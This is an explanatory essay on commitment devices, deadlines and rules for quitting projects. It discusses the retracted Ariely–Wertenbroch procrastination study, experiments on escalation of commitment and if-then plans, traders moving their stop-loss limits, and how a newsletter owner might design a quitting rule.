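Nobody has established who altered the data. Wertenbroch wrote that he never had the data for the published studies, that the evidence of tampering was convincing, and that "much or all of the data" were false. He asked the journal's editor to retract the paper on 23 July, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that his records and memory were not sufficient to answer the questions raised. In a later video, he said the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened.

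### What survives without it

Wertenbroch separates the demand for precommitment, which he considers fairly robust, from the effect of deadlines on performance, for which the retracted paper no longer provides any evidence. This distinction also helps in judging how much the retraction weakens the review by Bryan and colleagues. The retracted paper was one of only three that their 2009 draft discussed as laboratory evidence of people using commitment, and they cited it for both demand and effectiveness.

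The other two studies are narrower. Read and colleagues had people choose three films to watch on three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 71 percent picked a highbrow film for the last day, compared with about 45 percent of those who chose on the day. Choosing in advance changed what people watched, but the experimenters decided who did so, so the study does not show demand for commitment. Trope and Fishbach asked people to set their own penalty for breaking a fast before a medical test. People facing three days without sugary food set an average penalty of $3.86, against $1.49 for those facing six hours. This suggests demand for commitment, but it does not show that the penalties worked.

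The review's broader conclusions still stand because they rest mainly on field studies, including the first savings trial and the smoking trial. John's later study also supports the review's claim that people may not choose the best commitments for themselves. But the review no longer has evidence that people work better when they can set their own deadlines.

### How a deadline can hurt

Other experiments suggest that deadlines can make people less likely to finish a task. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 study by Burger, Charness and Lynham, who offered participants $95 for completing 75 hours of study in a set place over five weeks. Some also had to complete about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. About 40 percent of this group finished, compared with over 60 percent of those who could spread the hours as they liked.

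The final version of Bisin and Hyndman's student experiment, published in 2020, had a similar result. Students earned nothing for a late or unfinished task, and they did worse with deadlines than without them, apparently because they put off the work until the deadline was close and then found it harder than expected. Participants in the proofreading task were only fined for late texts and earned money for partial work, which may be why deadlines did no visible harm there.

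A deadline has a drawback even for someone who never procrastinates, because it removes the option of doing the task later, when it might be easier. Suppose a finished report is worth 10 units to a student, and writing it takes 4 units of effort in a free week or 12 in a busy one. Writing it is worthwhile only in a free week, and each week is equally likely to be free or busy. With three weeks available, she has an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one free week. If the report is due after the first week, her chance falls to 50 percent.

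Suppose instead that she has a β of 0.5 and is naive about it. In a free first week, writing the report is worth −4 + 0.5 × 10 = +1 to her. She expects that if she waits, she will write it in the next free week, and she has a 75 percent chance of getting one in the two weeks left. Waiting therefore seems to be worth more, at 0.5 × 0.75 × (10 − 4) = 2.25. She makes the same mistake in the second week, so she writes the report only if the third week is free. Her chance of finishing is 50 percent, the same as with a one-week deadline, though the deadline would make her finish sooner.

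Hyndman and Bisin draw a similar conclusion from their replication, in which intermediate deadlines led people to finish earlier but not to do better. Deadlines help more when delay itself makes the work harder, for instance because several tasks pile up at the end. Yet participants in the replication who had only a final deadline could let all three texts pile up, and those with evenly spaced deadlines still had no detectable advantage.

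## What the research implies for rules about quitting

A quitting rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a person or group will stop a project. Maria's resolution to close her newsletter if it has fewer than 500 subscribers at the end of June is an example. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who now advises companies on decisions, calls such rules kill criteria in her book *Quit* (2022). Her formula combines a measurable state with a date, and the quotation collection Quotewise gives it as "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." According to the notes for her interview on the podcast Coaching for Leaders, people should set the rule early, when their emotions are less likely to sway them.

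Duke's formula is an if-then plan in which the date and the missed target are the cue and quitting is the response. It is harder to carry out than most of the plans psychologists have tested. Maria can't see "fewer than 500 subscribers" the way she would see a triangle on a screen. She has to look up the number, which may take a plan of its own, and then quit something she has worked on for months.

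The date in a quitting rule sets when to review the evidence. It does not have to improve anyone's work, so the retraction of Ariely and Wertenbroch's deadline study does not weaken the case for the rule.

### Why people carry on after bad news

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a failing course of action after bad news about it. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw introduced a widely used test of it in 1976. Participants play an executive who puts money into one of two company divisions, learn how that division has performed, and then decide how much more to give it. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer name self-justification and loss aversion as two important causes of escalation in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (2017).

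People may stick to a failing choice to avoid admitting that it was a mistake, an explanation known as self-justification. In support of this, Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, cite findings that people persist more when they made the choice themselves, and most when they had to defend it before the bad news came. Another explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Stopping makes a loss certain, while carrying on leaves some chance of recovering it, so people may prefer even a poor gamble to stopping. Henderson and colleagues also mention a wish to finish what one has started, and note that some researchers doubt that any single explanation is sufficient.

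The executive has the figures in front of him, so forgetting doesn't explain his escalation. Escalation also differs from present bias, which depends on when the benefits and downsides of a choice arrive. If closing the newsletter had no immediate downside for Maria, present bias would give her no reason to carry on. She might still carry on because closing it would mean that all those evenings had been a mistake. A friend who took over the newsletter would have to pay the same refunds but would have no earlier choice to defend.

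### Planning to switch or planning to think

Henderson and colleagues tested whether if-then plans help people abandon a failing approach. They gave 183 people at the University of Hamburg what they described as a general knowledge test. Participants chose one of three strategies, which differed in how many questions appeared on the screen at once, and wrote down why they had chosen it. The strategies made no difference to the results.

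One group then began the test. The others first told themselves that they would work only with the best strategy. Some of them added a plan to act: "If I receive disappointing feedback, then I'll switch my strategy!" Others added a plan to reflect, which began the same way but ended with "then I'll think about how things have been going with my strategy!"

The test had 20 screens. On the first ten, the computer reported success half the time. On the next ten, it reported success nine times to some participants and once to others. Everyone then received a mediocre score for the *first* ten screens and could either continue or change strategy. The table shows the share who changed strategy.

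| Instruction | After a recent decline | After a recent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| Goal and plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Goal and plan to think | 70% | 35% |

A goal alone made little difference. People who planned to switch did so more often whatever the recent trend, while those who planned to think switched more often only when their performance had been falling, so they were using newer evidence that was not reflected in the score.

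Each cell of the table represents only 22 to 24 people. The evidence that the effect of planning to think depended on the trend fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07). The overall effect of the plan to switch converts to a d of about 0.5, which is probably too high, since it is more than twice the top of the bias-corrected range for if-then plans in general. Even with an effect that large, more than four in ten people who had planned to switch did not. Switching was also easy, because people lost nothing by it and could still pursue the same goal in another way.

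In an earlier pilot study, people with a plan to switch were no more dissatisfied with their strategy than the others, but they abandoned it more often. The plan seems to have helped them act on a dissatisfaction that both groups felt.

In their second study, Henderson and colleagues looked at rushed decisions. They asked 48 people at New York University to imagine commuting to a new job and to choose how to get there. Participants then learned that they had been late on seven of the last ten days and that their boss was unhappy about it. Each participant had either a plan to switch or a plan to think, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to change their mode of travel.

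Without a time limit, people who had planned to switch and people who had planned to think both averaged about 4.5. With 5.5 seconds to answer, those who had planned to switch averaged 6.7. Those who had planned to think averaged 4.1, which was not significantly different from their score without a limit. This suggests that a plan to think is of little use to someone who has no time to think. But each condition had only 12 people, and the commute was imaginary. Everyone also had a plan, so the study can't show that either plan was better than none.

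Doerflinger and colleagues tried a more general instruction: "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" They first tested it on 83 participants in a version of Staw's investment task. Those with the plan tended to give less to the division they had originally chosen, after both good and bad news. The plan's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of news (p = 0.57). The plan may have made people more willing to change course without making them better at judging when to do so.

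Their two card-game experiments are better evidence, because players faced real odds and could win money. Participants played 40 rounds of simplified poker against a computer whose cards they could see. To stay in, they had to put in 10 points at first, and the amount doubled with each new card, up to 160. Among 63 players, those who had planned to deliberate followed the odds more closely than those who had planned to decide "quickly and spontaneously", and took longer over bad hands.

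That result might only mean that planning to be hasty does harm. The second experiment, with 102 players, therefore added a group with a goal but no plan. The deliberators again followed the odds more closely than the spontaneous players, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The goal-only group fell between the two, so it remains unclear whether planning to deliberate is better than making no plan.

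Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) targeted self-justification directly in *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*. Groups of three students acted as a city council funding a kindergarten. The news about the project got worse over three rounds, and in the last round they learned that there was oil in the sandbox. Some groups planned that whenever they had to decide how much to spend, they would look at the kindergarten as impartial outsiders who had no part in the council's earlier choices.

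In the first study, with 39 groups, those with an if-then plan to be neutral observers cut their spending, while those that made the same resolution without the if-then form kept spending at a high level. In the second, with 46 groups, those with the plan held their spending steady, while those with only a goal of deciding well, or no goal, increased theirs. But no group in either study spent less than half of its available budget, which was roughly what the kindergarten needed to continue as planned, so no council gave up the project. Continuing may have been sensible, since nothing in the scenario implied that the kindergarten was doomed.

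Gollwitzer co-wrote all three papers, and they use similar methods, so they don't independently confirm one another. A large replication by researchers with no connection to him would be more informative than another small study of the same kind.

### Limits that people set and then move

Probably the most familiar quitting rule is to stop when the budget runs out. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, studied the role of budgeting in how people respond to money they have already spent. Henderson and colleagues cite research on budgets to suggest that deciding in advance when to stop may help people overcome escalation. A budget is easy to check, but it is based on what a project has cost rather than its likely return, so it can end a project just before it pays off.

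Investors offer a more direct test because many state in advance how much they are willing to lose. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) analysed the records of 187,521 traders at an online brokerage. The brokerage required traders to set a loss limit and a gain limit when they opened a position, and it closed the position automatically if the price reached either. Traders could move the limits at any time before that.

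Traders most often planned to stop after a small loss but hold out for a larger gain. After losses, however, they most often moved the loss limit further away, and after gains they tended to sell before reaching the gain limit. The typical position lasted only 3.6 hours, so new information about the asset probably explains few of these changes. Traders closed 46 percent of positions without revising their limits.

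Heimer and colleagues found the same reversal in experiments where people could take up to 26 even bets of 50 cents and stop whenever they liked. Participants in one experiment set limits that they could later override, and 80.7 percent of those who reached a limit kept gambling. Yet people with these limits had been as willing to start as people with binding ones, which Heimer and colleagues call an "illusion of commitment". A quitting rule that nobody enforces can therefore do harm, because it may persuade someone to start a project they would otherwise have avoided.

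Their explanation relies on how people weigh chances and losses. Suppose a gambler can take two even bets of $1 and plans to stop if she loses the first. This gives her one chance in four of winning $2, one in four of breaking even, and one in two of losing $1. The plan is attractive because people give too much weight to a small chance of a relatively large win. But after losing the first bet, she can accept the $1 loss or take an even chance of winning it back or losing $2. Losing a second dollar hurts less than losing the first, so she is tempted to bet again. The standard model of present bias does not predict this pattern of carrying on too long after losses and stopping too soon after wins.

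These bets had an expected value of zero, so gamblers who abandoned their limits lost nothing on average. To test whether abandoning them was still a mistake, Heimer and colleagues asked another group, after one bet, for the most they would be willing to lose or win in total. Even people who had just lost chose to stop after smaller losses than gains. This supports treating the original plan as the better guide to what people want, though it does not settle whether the plan should override a later change of mind.

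### Reminders and automatic orders

If people abandon their limits, it matters whether they need a reminder or something stronger. *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2016) compared the two. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell winning investments more readily than losing ones. In the experiment, 72 participants traded six assets, each with its own fixed chance of rising in every round. Participants did not know these chances, so a falling price was a sign of a bad asset and a reason to sell.

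One group traded without price limits. A second could set limits at which the computer would sell automatically. A third could set the same limits as a plan for when to sell, but when the price reached one, the computer only notified them instead of selling. The table shows how often participants sold when they had the opportunity.

| Condition | Losing assets sold | Winning assets sold |
|---|---|---|
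| No limits | 5.9% | 14.1% |
| Limits with automatic sale | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| Limits with a reminder only | 5.0% | 13.8% |

The reminder condition is close to a pure test of a quitting rule. Participants had chosen the cue and the response, and the computer made sure they noticed the cue, yet they sold no more of their losing assets than people without limits. Forgetting clearly doesn't explain this result. The participants had not rehearsed an if-then sentence, and doing so might have helped a little.

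Automatic sale made a large difference even though participants could easily avoid or reverse it. They could move their limits in any round, and they could buy an asset back at the same price right after the computer sold it. With automatic sale, they had to act to keep an asset rather than to sell it.

However, seven of the 22 people analysed in the automatic-sale group set no limits, and on average those seven also showed no disposition effect. Something besides the orders may have contributed, though seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The brokerage traders also had automatic orders but often moved them before they took effect, so an automatic order is a weak safeguard when its owner can watch the price approach the limit and change the order.

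### When stopping beats reviewing

Even a rule that someone enforces can give the wrong answer. Suppose a company has many projects that have missed a target. If it continues them, 30 percent will be worth +10 each and 70 percent will be worth −10 each. Stopping a project is worth 0.

| Policy after a missed target | Average value per project |
|---|---|
| Continue everything | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4.0 |
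| Stop automatically | 0 |
| Review, with a reviewer who is right 80% of the time | 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = +1.0 |
| Review, with a reviewer who continues every good project and 90% of bad ones | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = −3.3 |

The reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time does better than the automatic rule by saving most of the good projects. The lenient reviewer never closes a good project, but does little better than having no rule. If reviewers are equally good at recognising good and bad projects, they must be right more than 70 percent of the time to beat automatic stopping.

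That threshold depends on how reliably a missed target indicates that a project should be dropped. If only 10 percent of the projects that miss it are still worth continuing, a reviewer must be right more than 90 percent of the time. If half of them are, the reviewer need only be right more than half the time. A review is therefore less useful when a company has a good target.

Reviewers who started the project themselves are likely to be lenient, because they have a choice to defend. Maria is both founder and reviewer, which is a reason for her to stop automatically or ask someone else to decide.

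### Building a quitting rule

The cue should be an up-to-date number that predicts whether the project will succeed. In Henderson and colleagues' test, the disappointing score did not include the ten most recent screens, so the plan to switch made people abandon a strategy that seemed to be improving. Maria's total of 340 has a similar weakness, because it would be the same whether she gained 60 subscribers in June or lost 60. A clear boundary also leaves less room for the reinterpretation Schelling warned about, and a specific cue makes her less likely to quit in the wrong situation, such as after one bad week in March.

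Stopping is the better response when the target is a good predictor or when the decision will fall at a stressful moment. A review makes more sense when recent events could change the decision and there is time to consider them. Duke recommends both kinds of rule. According to the San Diego Union-Tribune's *Do you know when to quit?*, she also advises people to repeat a goal's cost-benefit analysis at set intervals. Whether the rule calls for stopping or a review, the first step should be small and definite. For example, Maria could write the closing email in January, so that in June somebody only has to send it.

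Who enforces the rule probably matters more than how it is worded, given how little the reminders achieved. Wieber and colleagues mention Staw's 1981 proposal to remove the people who made the first decision from later ones. Someone working alone can approximate this by giving the decision to a friend. In the Coaching for Leaders notes, Duke advises finding someone who loves you but "doesn't care about your feelings". A hard commitment, such as a forfeit for carrying on, could also work, but the forfeit would have to be larger than the penalties that so many of John's savers chose and then paid.

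None of the studies above tested these arrangements on real projects, so the case for them is partly inferred from quizzes, card games and trading. The inference is strongest for automatic stopping when losses are easy to measure, and weaker for a newsletter or a research programme, whose value is hard to measure.

Exceptions are useful because a project can miss its target and still be worth continuing, but Maria should not grant them herself in June. In January, she could write into the rule that her friend may allow a single three-month extension if the newsletter gains at least 60 paying subscribers in June. At that rate, 340 subscribers would become 520 by the end of September. She should also rule out price cuts and free subscriptions in advance, since she could use them to reach 60 without improving the newsletter.
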